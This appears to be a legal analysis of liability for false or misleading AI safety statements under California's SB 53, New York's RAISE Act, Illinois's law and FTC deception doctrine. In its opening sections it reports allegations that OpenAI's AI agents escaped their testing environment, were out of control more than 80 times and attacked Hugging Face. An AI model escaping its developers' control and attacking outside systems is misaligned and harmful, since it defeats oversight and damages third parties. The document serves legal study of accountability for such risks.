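# Legal liability for false or misleading safety statements by AI developers

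## What is an AI safety statement, and what makes one legally false?

An AI safety statement is a claim that an AI developer makes about how dangerous its models are, how it tests and guards them, or what it will do if a risk appears. Customers, regulators and the public rely on these claims because they have few other ways of learning what happens inside the companies. General law on advertising, fraud and contracts has long covered false business claims. Since January 2026, a California statute has also prohibited developers of the most powerful models from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly over its public assurances about how it tests its models.

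### Where developers make safety statements

Companies make their most formal safety statements in a frontier AI framework, a published document that sets out how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice does not meet this definition, even if the harm is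 severe.

Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards. SB 53 requires a transparency report, but a system card can serve as one. The largest companies must summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Developers also make less formal statements outside these documents, including in executives' interviews and essays. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one essay in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for spreading AI widely. Companies make safety claims in advertising too. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that OpenAI ran LinkedIn ads telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections", a claim Florida disputes in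 its own lawsuit.

Developers also make safety statements that the public doesn't see. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, and it exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. Companies also answer subpoenas. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Such an admission is itself a safety statement, and prosecutors can compare it with the company's public ones.

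The same statement can be actionable in one setting but not in another, because each body of law protects a different audience. Advertising law protects consumers, contract law protects the buyer, and a duty to answer a regulator truthfully protects the regulator's work.

### From voluntary pledge to required document

No law required the early versions of these documents. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, by the count in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially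 the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The pledges became more specific in May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul. The UK government announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had promised to publish safety frameworks defining the threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

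California then made the practice mandatory for large frontier developers through SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 after vetoing a stricter one, SB 1047. The legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. SB 53 therefore requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

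New York's legislature repeated the California finding almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its act also requires yearly audits by independent third parties, starting in January 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of late November 2026 no federal statute overrode the state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would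 limit new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants state laws that are more protective to survive.

The states left most of the content of these frameworks to the companies. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but it does not set the thresholds. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Each company therefore writes the rules that bind it and has a reason to word them cautiously. The main policy question about these laws is whether they lead to more accurate statements or only vaguer ones.

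### Facts, promises and opinions

Suppose a developer publishes three statements about a new model: "Every test run is monitored," "We will pause if the model crosses this line," and "We believe the risk is low." All three are reassuring, but they can be false in different ways.

The sentence about monitoring states a present fact, so a court can check the company's own logs to determine whether it was true when published. Much of the California case concerns claims of this type. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before July 2026 the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the testing environment. That month the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

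The sentence about pausing is a promise. Nobody can check it when it is published, because it concerns a future event, but it implies a present fact, that the company intends to keep it. If executives had already decided never to pause, the sentence misrepresented their intentions. If they meant it in 2024 and changed their minds in 2026, they broke a promise but did not lie. The Seoul pledge not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk is also a promise.

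The sentence about low risk is an opinion. It can be false if the speaker does not believe it, and misleading if it implies a basis that does not exist, such as tests that no one ran. A court can check very little in Altman and Pachocki's remark that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and even less in puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

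In practice the categories overlap. "We believe the risk is low because outside testers found no working attack" combines an opinion with a factual claim that supports it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave. That is phrased as a fact, but "significantly" could describe a wide range of increases.

A company that writes "we followed our framework" is stating as fact that it kept every promise in the framework. If it promised a safeguard in 2024 and skipped it in 2026, it broke a promise, and a system card that reports the safeguard as in place contains a false statement. The state laws expressly forbid large developers to mislead anyone about compliance with their own frameworks.

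### The elements of liability

Lawyers break a legal claim into elements, the separate points a plaintiff must prove. The routes to liability for a safety statement require different combinations of the same few elements.

Liability requires a statement or a misleading omission. Silence alone is rarely enough, but a half-truth often is. For example, a system card is misleading if it reports nine tests the model passed but omits a tenth it failed. The lawsuit described in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* relies partly on this idea, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. Some omissions are lawful. SB 53, as codified in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lets developers redact required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,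 public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, which warns readers that material is missing, and must keep the full text for five years.

The statement must be false or misleading, and a literally true sentence can mislead. "Every test run is monitored" would mislead if one employee skimmed the logs a month later, because most readers would assume someone could intervene during the run.

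The falsehood must also be material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person it addresses. A false report that a model failed every test of bioweapons knowledge would almost certainly be material, while an error in the list of languages it supports would seldom be. For an advertisement, the relevant decision is whether to buy. It is harder to say whose decision counts for a framework that officials, business customers and worried citizens all read, and SB 53 does not define "material".

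Some routes to liability ignore the speaker's state of mind, some require carelessness, and fraud requires knowledge that the statement was false or reckless indifference to its truth. New York's act originally covered only developers who "knowingly" made false or misleading statements in the required documents, according to the National Law Review. The amended version drops that word and excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that carelessly made a false statement it believed may therefore be liable now, though it would not have been under the original text.

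Reliance means that someone acted on the statement, and harm means that they lost something as a result. Both are hard to prove when the statement is about catastrophic risk. Few people choose a chatbot subscription based on the developer's bioweapons thresholds, and the catastrophe may never happen. If the law required proof of reliance and harm, most false statements about catastrophic risk would go unpunished until after a disaster.

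The table gives the general rule for each route. States and courts differ at the edges.

| Route | Statement or omission | False or misleading | Material | State of mind | Reliance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | Statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Yes | Yes | Good faith plus reasonableness excuses | No | No |
| Consumer protection (suit by a public authority) | Either | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Yes | Generally none | No | No |
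| Fraud | Either, but silence only where there is a duty to speak | Yes | Yes | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent that others rely | Yes | Yes |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Mainly statements of existing fact | Yes | Yes | Carelessness | Yes | Yes, usually financial |
| Express warranty | Fact or promise that forms part of a sale | Product does not match it | Must be part of the bargain | None | Courts differ | Yes |
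| EU consumer law | Either | Yes | Likely to change a consumer's decision | None | No | No |
| EU AI Act (answers to the European Commission) | Information supplied on request | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | No separate test | Intent or negligence | No | No |

Claims that don't require proof of reliance or harm are mostly reserved for public authorities, which seek penalties or court orders. A private plaintiff who wants compensation usually has to prove both. Warranty is also unusual because a seller who made an honest promise about a product can still owe damages if the product falls short of it.

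The routes also overlap. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under powers to enforce both the state's deceptive practices statute and the common law, the judge-made rules that include fraud. New York's act expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so one misleading sentence in a system card could expose a developer to liability through several of the routes in the table.

### A false statement, a broken promise and an unsafe product

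In public debate about AI companies, people tend to conflate three wrongs: saying something false, breaking a published promise, and building an unsafe product. Each can occur without the others. A company that reports tests it never ran has made a false statement, even if its model turns out to be harmless. A company that skips a safeguard its framework requires, and says so the same day, has broken its promise but deceived nobody. A company that fully discloses a model's dangers, complies with its own lax framework, and releases the model has made no false statement and broken no promise, but its product is still unsafe.

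New York's act treats a forbidden statement and a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as separate grounds for a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state whether or not anyone suffered harm. An early accusation under the California law was about a broken promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). To prove this, an enforcer would have to show what the framework required and what OpenAI did. Proving a false statement would also require a statement in which the company claimed to have complied.

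The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not ban unsafe models as such. New York's original act banned deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. The 2026 text that replaced it dropped this ban. The laws instead require developers to make disclosures, tell the truth and keep their promises, and they leave unsafe products to older law.

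California's suit against OpenAI shows why prosecutors also use that older law. Bonta brought it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance. The opening pages combine three allegations: OpenAI's assurances misled customers and the public, the company broke its own internal policies, and it tested dangerous models in an environment that could not contain them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That defence mainly addresses the charge of unsafe testing. It is much weaker against the charge of deception, because a company's description of its safeguards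 can be untrue even if the whole industry shares the problem.

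## What do state frontier AI laws forbid developers to say?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly identical rules on what a frontier developer may not say. California's came first and appear in section 22757.12(e) in AGORA's copy of SB 53. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frontier AI frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

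### What the California bans cover

SB 53 bans developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk in almost any setting. The ban is not limited to frameworks and transparency reports, so it also covers interviews, advertisements, letters to legislators and the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the state.

The ban covers only statements about the developer's own frontier models and its own management of risk, so a chief executive who makes false claims about a rival's model does not break it. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, risk from lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

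Those exclusions could help a developer that has said something untrue. If it claimed that its model refuses every question about anthrax, but the model repeats what any textbook contains, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk was involved. An enforcer would probably answer that the claim described a safeguard, and so concerned the company's management of catastrophic risk. SB 53 supports that answer by requiring courts to construe it liberally. But most everyday complaints about chatbots are plainly outside the ban. For example, OpenAI advertised "always-on teen safety protections", which Florida disputes. Even if those protections did not exist, advertising them would not breach SB 53.

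The separate ban on false claims about the framework largely overlaps with the general ban. A framework is by definition a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so most lies about following one would break the general ban too. The separate ban matters mainly in borderline cases. For example, a large developer that falsely stated that its board had reviewed the framework in March might argue that a board meeting has little to do with catastrophic risk. That argument would not work against a ban on false claims about implementing the framework.

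### The good-faith exception

A developer can use the exception only if its statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely believes its model is harmless but ignored its own test results meets only the good faith requirement. An executive who thinks a claim is false lacks good faith, even if a consultant's report makes the claim look reasonable.

The exception is written in the past tense, so it depends on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it made the statement. A system card that was reasonable in May does not become unlawful if outside researchers find a serious flaw in July, and SB 53 contains no general duty to correct old statements. But if the developer repeats the claim in August, it makes a new statement and has to account for the July finding. It is less clear whether leaving the May card on the website counts as repeating the claim.

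SB 53 also does not specify who must prove good faith. Courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception, which would matter here because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

Legislators added the exception late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Much of the narrowing happened within about a week. The bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and legislators had watered it down by 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

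The changes also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty. Removing the audits made the good-faith exception more useful to developers, because the exception depends on what a company knew and how carefully it checked, and an auditor's report would have given the state an outside record of both.

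The committee's analysis does not identify who asked for the exception. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, complaining that it "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for enforcement to focus on material failures and for developers to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. The enacted law has no grace period.

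### The duty to follow the framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and makes failure to do so a separate ground for a penalty. A company that skips a promised security review to meet a deadline therefore breaks the law, even if it openly admits skipping the review.

The good-faith exception does not protect a company that breaches its own framework, because it applies only to the subdivision on statements. A reasonable, honest mistake excuses an inaccurate sentence in a system card but not a failure to apply a promised safeguard. SB 53 is therefore stricter about broken promises than about false statements. It also doesn't expressly require a breach of the framework to be material before a penalty applies, although the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

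How much a company must do depends on what it wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill does not set particular standards for the disclosures. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten required topics. "We use outside testers where appropriate" describes an approach, and it would be very hard to breach. New York's law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. This small difference in wording gives New York officials a basis for arguing that a vague framework does not comply.

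A developer may also change the promises in its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change. If it drops a safeguard on 1 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March, the public version is out of date for four weeks. The company could argue that it complied throughout with its framework as amended. But if a spokesperson said on 15 March that the company was following its published framework, that statement would be false.

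### New York's two versions

As first signed, the RAISE Act banned knowing falsehoods and knowing omissions, but only in the required safety documents. In 2026 the New York State Legislature replaced that text with section 1421, which copies California's two bans and its good-faith exception.

The change mostly helps enforcers, because it is hard to prove what a company knew when hundreds of employees each know some of the facts. The new clause also covers statements outside the required documents, such as a claim on a podcast.

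However, New York dropped the express reference to omissions. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous cyber capability and knowingly leaves it out of its transparency report. Under the first version, the omission itself could have been the violation. Now the Attorney General would have to show that the omission made the rest of the report misleading, or that the report lacked a summary the law requires. Both arguments could succeed, but they are less direct. Legislators can easily write a broader rule. For example, a separate Illinois bill would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" from a certification that some developers file with the state.

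New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts. The statement contains nothing about model safety, but the law penalises false information in it even if the developer gave it in good faith. The law also lets the state's Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication requirements, including a rule that developers send it their frameworks directly.

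### Illinois and its auditors

The false-statement clause in Illinois's SB 315, section 10(f) of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats both bans and the exception. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish and follow a framework until 1 January 2028.

Section 10(f) sets no later starting date, so it appears to apply throughout 2027. A large developer could therefore break Illinois law that year by lying about a framework that Illinois does not yet require. The act's definition of a framework does not depend on whether Illinois requires one, and a large developer covered by California's law should already have one.

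| | California SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |
| Where the statement appears | Anywhere | In connection with required safety documents | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Express ban on omissions | No | Yes | No | No |
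| State of mind | Excused if in good faith and reasonable | Knowledge required | Excused if in good faith and reasonable | Excused if in good faith and reasonable |

The yearly audits in Illinois could make the ban on false statements much easier to enforce. Auditors must examine compliance with all of Section 10, which includes the ban. Read literally, this requires them to consider whether a developer's safety claims were true as well as whether its safeguards worked. They can see the unredacted versions of published documents, and their reports must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If an auditor reports that a company skipped its outside testing and the company still claims that it tested every model, the company will have trouble proving good faith.

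Illinois, unlike California and New York, also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

### Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue

All three laws forbid every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses cover only large ones. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), for example, allows a civil penalty where "a large frontier developer" makes a forbidden statement. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue that made up its bioweapons test results would break all three laws, but none sets a penalty for it.

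This gap also covers some companies that are not small in the usual sense. The threshold depends on revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large, while an independent start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing does not. Few such companies may exist now, because only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the gap is likely to matter more each year.

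In their joint letter to the legislature opposing SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups argued that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

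The ban still has some effect on smaller developers. California could argue that making a statement SB 53 forbids is an unlawful business practice under its Unfair Competition Law. A developer would reply that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large companies, and that the state should not use another statute to avoid that limit. I think the state has the better argument, because SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

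In California and Illinois, a frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against an employee responsible for addressing critical safety risks who reports a suspected violation to the Attorney General. A false statement about catastrophic risk counts as a violation even when the law sets no penalty for it. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so its ban on false statements has the least practical force against smaller developers of the three states' bans.

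### Applying the law to one statement

A large developer with $2 billion in revenue might release a model in February 2027 with a system card that reads, "Independent experts tested this model for biological weapons risk, as our framework requires, and found no serious failure."

The experts had in fact tested a version from three weeks earlier. The company then retrained the model to refuse fewer harmless questions and released it without repeating the tests. One expert had also emailed the company to say that the earlier version gave useful advice about a dangerous pathogen after many attempts. The employee who received the email forgot to forward it to the people writing the card.

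The company is a large frontier developer, so both bans and the penalty clause apply. The sentence concerns a catastrophic risk, since the list of those risks includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. The words "as our framework requires" also make the sentence a claim about compliance.

The phrase "this model" is at least misleading, because readers would assume that the experts tested the version on sale. The claim of "no serious failure" is harder to judge, because it depends on how useful the advice was. Both errors are probably material. A business or official deciding how much to trust the model would want to know that nobody outside the company had tested the released version.

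The company would then invoke the exception. The people who wrote the card believed it, but SB 53 doesn't settle whether the company's good faith depends on them alone or also on the employee with the email. The Attorney General would do better to argue that the statement was unreasonable, because the company knew it had retrained the model and could have asked the experts to confirm the sentence before publishing it. I expect the exception to fail for the phrase "this model", but I am less sure about "no serious failure".

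Liability also depends on what the company promised in its framework. If it promised outside tests of the version it released, it broke its framework and is liable even if the exception excuses every statement in the card. If it promised only "appropriate external testing", it may not have broken the framework.

If the same company had $300 million in revenue, it would still have broken the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the framework duties would not have applied to it and SB 53 would have set no penalty for the violation. Under the first version of New York's law, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the company knew the card was false or misleading, which would have been harder because the email was never forwarded.

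### Federal law and the state bans

As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast reports that a December 2025 executive order told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some of them. Neither step repeals a state law, and the task force would have to win its challenges in court.

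The pending FRONTIER Act is a more direct threat because, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill would limit new state duties, including those on risk transparency. Those limits would clearly cover the duty to publish a framework. They would arguably also cover a ban on lying about risk, though a state could defend the ban as an ordinary rule against deception. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, which should protect the Unfair Competition Law but might not protect a clause written only for frontier developers.

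*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the full text of the revision that would spare more protective state laws was not yet public in late November. For false statements, it could be hard to decide whether a state law is more protective. If Congress banned only knowing falsehoods but included omissions, as New York first did, California's clause would be more protective because it covers careless falsehoods, but less protective because it doesn't cover omissions.

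California, New York and Illinois all allow a developer to follow a designated federal standard for reporting safety incidents. In California and New York, doing so satisfies only the state's incident-reporting duties. In Illinois, a developer that meets the federal standard counts as complying with "this Act" to that extent, so it might argue that it has also complied with the Act's ban on false statements. That argument looks weak unless the federal standard also regulates what developers say.

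## Can the FTC hold developers to safety promises as it did to privacy policies?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a developer that deceives customers about safety without a new AI law. It did the same for privacy in the late 1990s, when no general federal law required websites to publish privacy policies. Many companies published them voluntarily, and the FTC treated breaking one as a deceptive practice. Safety frameworks also began as voluntary documents, but a case about a framework is harder to bring because frameworks mostly concern disasters that could harm anyone, while privacy policies cover what will happen to customers' own data.

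### The three-part deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices but does not define "deceptive". The FTC explained the term in a 1983 policy statement that it still uses. ICLE, a research centre that takes an economic approach to law, describes the statement's three-part test in comments to the agency. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC must judge it from the viewpoint of a consumer, or a member of a specific group, who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service.

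Because the test depends only on what is likely, the FTC does not have to find a customer who read the claim, believed it and lost money. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the company's motive is also irrelevant. Section 5 therefore gives companies less protection for honest mistakes than SB 53, which has a good-faith exception.

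The FTC has to prove more when a company implies a claim than when it states one. "Outside experts test every model before release" is an express claim, which the FTC can presume is material. An advertisement showing a hospital ward above the words "AI you can count on" might imply that the model is safe for medical use, or it might imply nothing in particular. If the implied meaning is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. Once it has established the implied claim, it can presume materiality for some kinds of claim, including those about safety. Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

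Disclaimers in small print rarely excuse a misleading headline claim. ICLE notes that the terms of service for ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots warn users that answers may be wrong. Those warnings would help a company accused of promising perfect accuracy, but not one that falsely claimed outside experts had tested its model, because a user could believe both the warning and the claim.

Deception cases are much harder to build on silence. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, describes the International Harvester case, which concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel from their tanks. The FTC's staff argued that selling a tractor implied it had a basic level of safety. The commissioners rejected that theory because it would have expanded deception "virtually without limits", and they treated the company's silence as an unfair practice instead. An unfair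 practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC would therefore struggle to bring a deception case against a developer that publishes nothing about safety, even if its model is dangerous.

### How the FTC made privacy policies enforceable

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, a company that hosted free personal web pages. GeoCities had told members that it would not share optional details, such as their income and marital status, without permission. The FTC alleged that it gave them to outside marketers anyway. A settlement that became final in 1999 barred GeoCities from misrepresenting how it used personal information and required it to post a clear privacy notice. Because GeoCities had made members a promise, the FTC did not have to decide how much privacy they deserved.

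The FTC could apply the reasoning it used for privacy policies to a developer that promises customers an outside test of every release and then releases a model without one. The agency would not need to decide whether outside tests are necessary or whether that model was dangerous.

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers. It then rewrote the policy to permit this and applied the new version to customers who had provided their information under the old one. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new terms retroactively was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

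The Gateway case would be most useful against a developer whose customers cannot easily leave. If a hospital signed a three-year contract because a developer promised outside tests before each upgrade, and the developer deleted the promise six months later, the hospital would be in much the same position as Gateway's customers, who could not take their information back. Someone with a monthly chatbot subscription can cancel, so a retroactive change does them less harm. Following SB 53's procedure for changing a framework would not be a defence under the FTC Act if the developer had misled its customers.

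Facebook's case shows how a small first sanction can lead to a very large second one. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had repeatedly broken its privacy promises, and the settlement became final in 2012. Facebook paid no civil penalty, but it agreed not to misrepresent its privacy controls, to run a privacy programme, and to undergo independent assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the government's allegations that it had broken the order, partly by misleading users about their control over data that reached apps through their friends.

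The FTC built its privacy law mostly through settlements, so courts reviewed few of its theories. A frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue might prefer to litigate rather than settle, and a judge would then have to decide whether reasoning about personal data also applies to catastrophic risk.

### California's 2003 privacy law as a model for SB 53

At first, a company could avoid breaking a privacy policy by not publishing one. California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which took effect in July 2004, then required commercial websites and online services to post a privacy policy if they collected personal information from Californians. Few national companies could avoid Californian visitors, so in practice the law applied across the country.

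The 2003 law required companies to cover certain topics in their privacy policies but mostly let them choose their own practices. A company had to list the kinds of information its website collected and the kinds of outsiders it might share that information with, but it could comply by announcing that it shared nearly everything. SB 53 takes the same approach to safety frameworks.

SB 53 is stricter about broken promises than the 2003 privacy law. A company that departs from its own privacy policy violates the 2003 law only if it does so knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially. SB 53 does not expressly contain either limit for a developer that departs from its framework. The privacy law also gives a company 30 days after a warning to post a missing policy, and prosecutors have to use other statutes, mainly the Unfair Competition Law, to obtain penalties. SB 53 has no grace period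 and sets its own penalty.

California had required privacy policies for years by the time of the Facebook case, and the FTC still enforced what companies chose to write in them. A developer therefore could not escape Section 5 merely because a state had required it to publish its framework, although it could still argue that the framework was not meant for consumers.

### Consent orders, penalties and refunds

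The FTC settles most of its deception cases through consent orders. Its staff collect evidence, often with a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. If the commissioners have reason to believe a company broke the law, the agency and the company can negotiate an order, which the company usually signs without admitting the allegations. The FTC normally invites public comments for 30 days before it makes the order final. These orders typically last 20 years and require the company to keep records and report on its compliance.

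A company's first deception under Section 5 usually brings no civil penalty, because Congress reserved the penalties mainly for companies that disobey an FTC order. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. The FTC can seek a penalty for a first offence if the company knowingly broke a specific FTC rule, or knew the agency had already found the same practice unlawful in a litigated order. Neither exception readily applies to a false claim about a frontier model, because the FTC has no rule on such claims and has not litigated a similar case to a final order.

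For decades the FTC partly made up for this by asking federal courts to order companies to return customers' money. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. It held unanimously that the provision the FTC relied on authorised injunctions but not refunds. The agency can still seek refunds for a deceptive practice through a slower route. It must first win an administrative order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company can also agree to refunds in a settlement.

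For example, a developer might sell subscriptions by falsely advertising that independent experts tested every model. The FTC could order the developer to stop, but could not fine it for the first campaign, and might spend years trying to recover the subscription fees. If the developer signed a consent order and then repeated the claim, each misleading advertisement could add to the penalty. The FTC's main threat to a first offender is therefore two decades of supervision under a consent order.

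An FTC order must be specific enough for a court to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out one that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not say what the company had to do. An order to "keep frontier models reasonably safe" would have the same defect. The FTC would do better to require an outside test before each release and name the risks the test must cover.

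A later administration can weaken or cancel these orders. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. DiResta, in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, gives the example of the FTC setting aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The agency has continued to pursue companies over allegedly deceptive claims about what their AI products can do. A false safety claim fits that category better than the Rytr case did, but a developer could reasonably doubt that a 20-year order would stay in force for its full term.

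### Who is the consumer of a safety framework?

Many readers of a safety framework, such as officials and journalists, are not deciding whether to buy anything. A developer accused of deception could argue that its framework is a policy document and, like a letter to a legislator, falls outside Section 5 even if it is misleading and the developer also sells chatbots.

That argument is weaker when the claim appears in sales material. If a developer's website for business customers says that its "industry-leading safety framework" governs every model, it has invited buyers to rely on the framework. The FTC can also protect organisations as consumers. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-assisted weapons scanners to schools and other venues, of making false claims about how well the scanners worked. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A bank or hospital that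 buys access to a frontier model is a similar customer, and is more likely than an individual subscriber to ask how the developer tested the model.

A developer would have a weaker defence in arguing that hardly anyone reads its framework. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies either, and the FTC enforced them without proving that users had relied on particular sentences. The FTC would still have to prove that the framework's claims were material. It could start from the presumption that express claims and safety claims are material, but the developer could try to rebut it.

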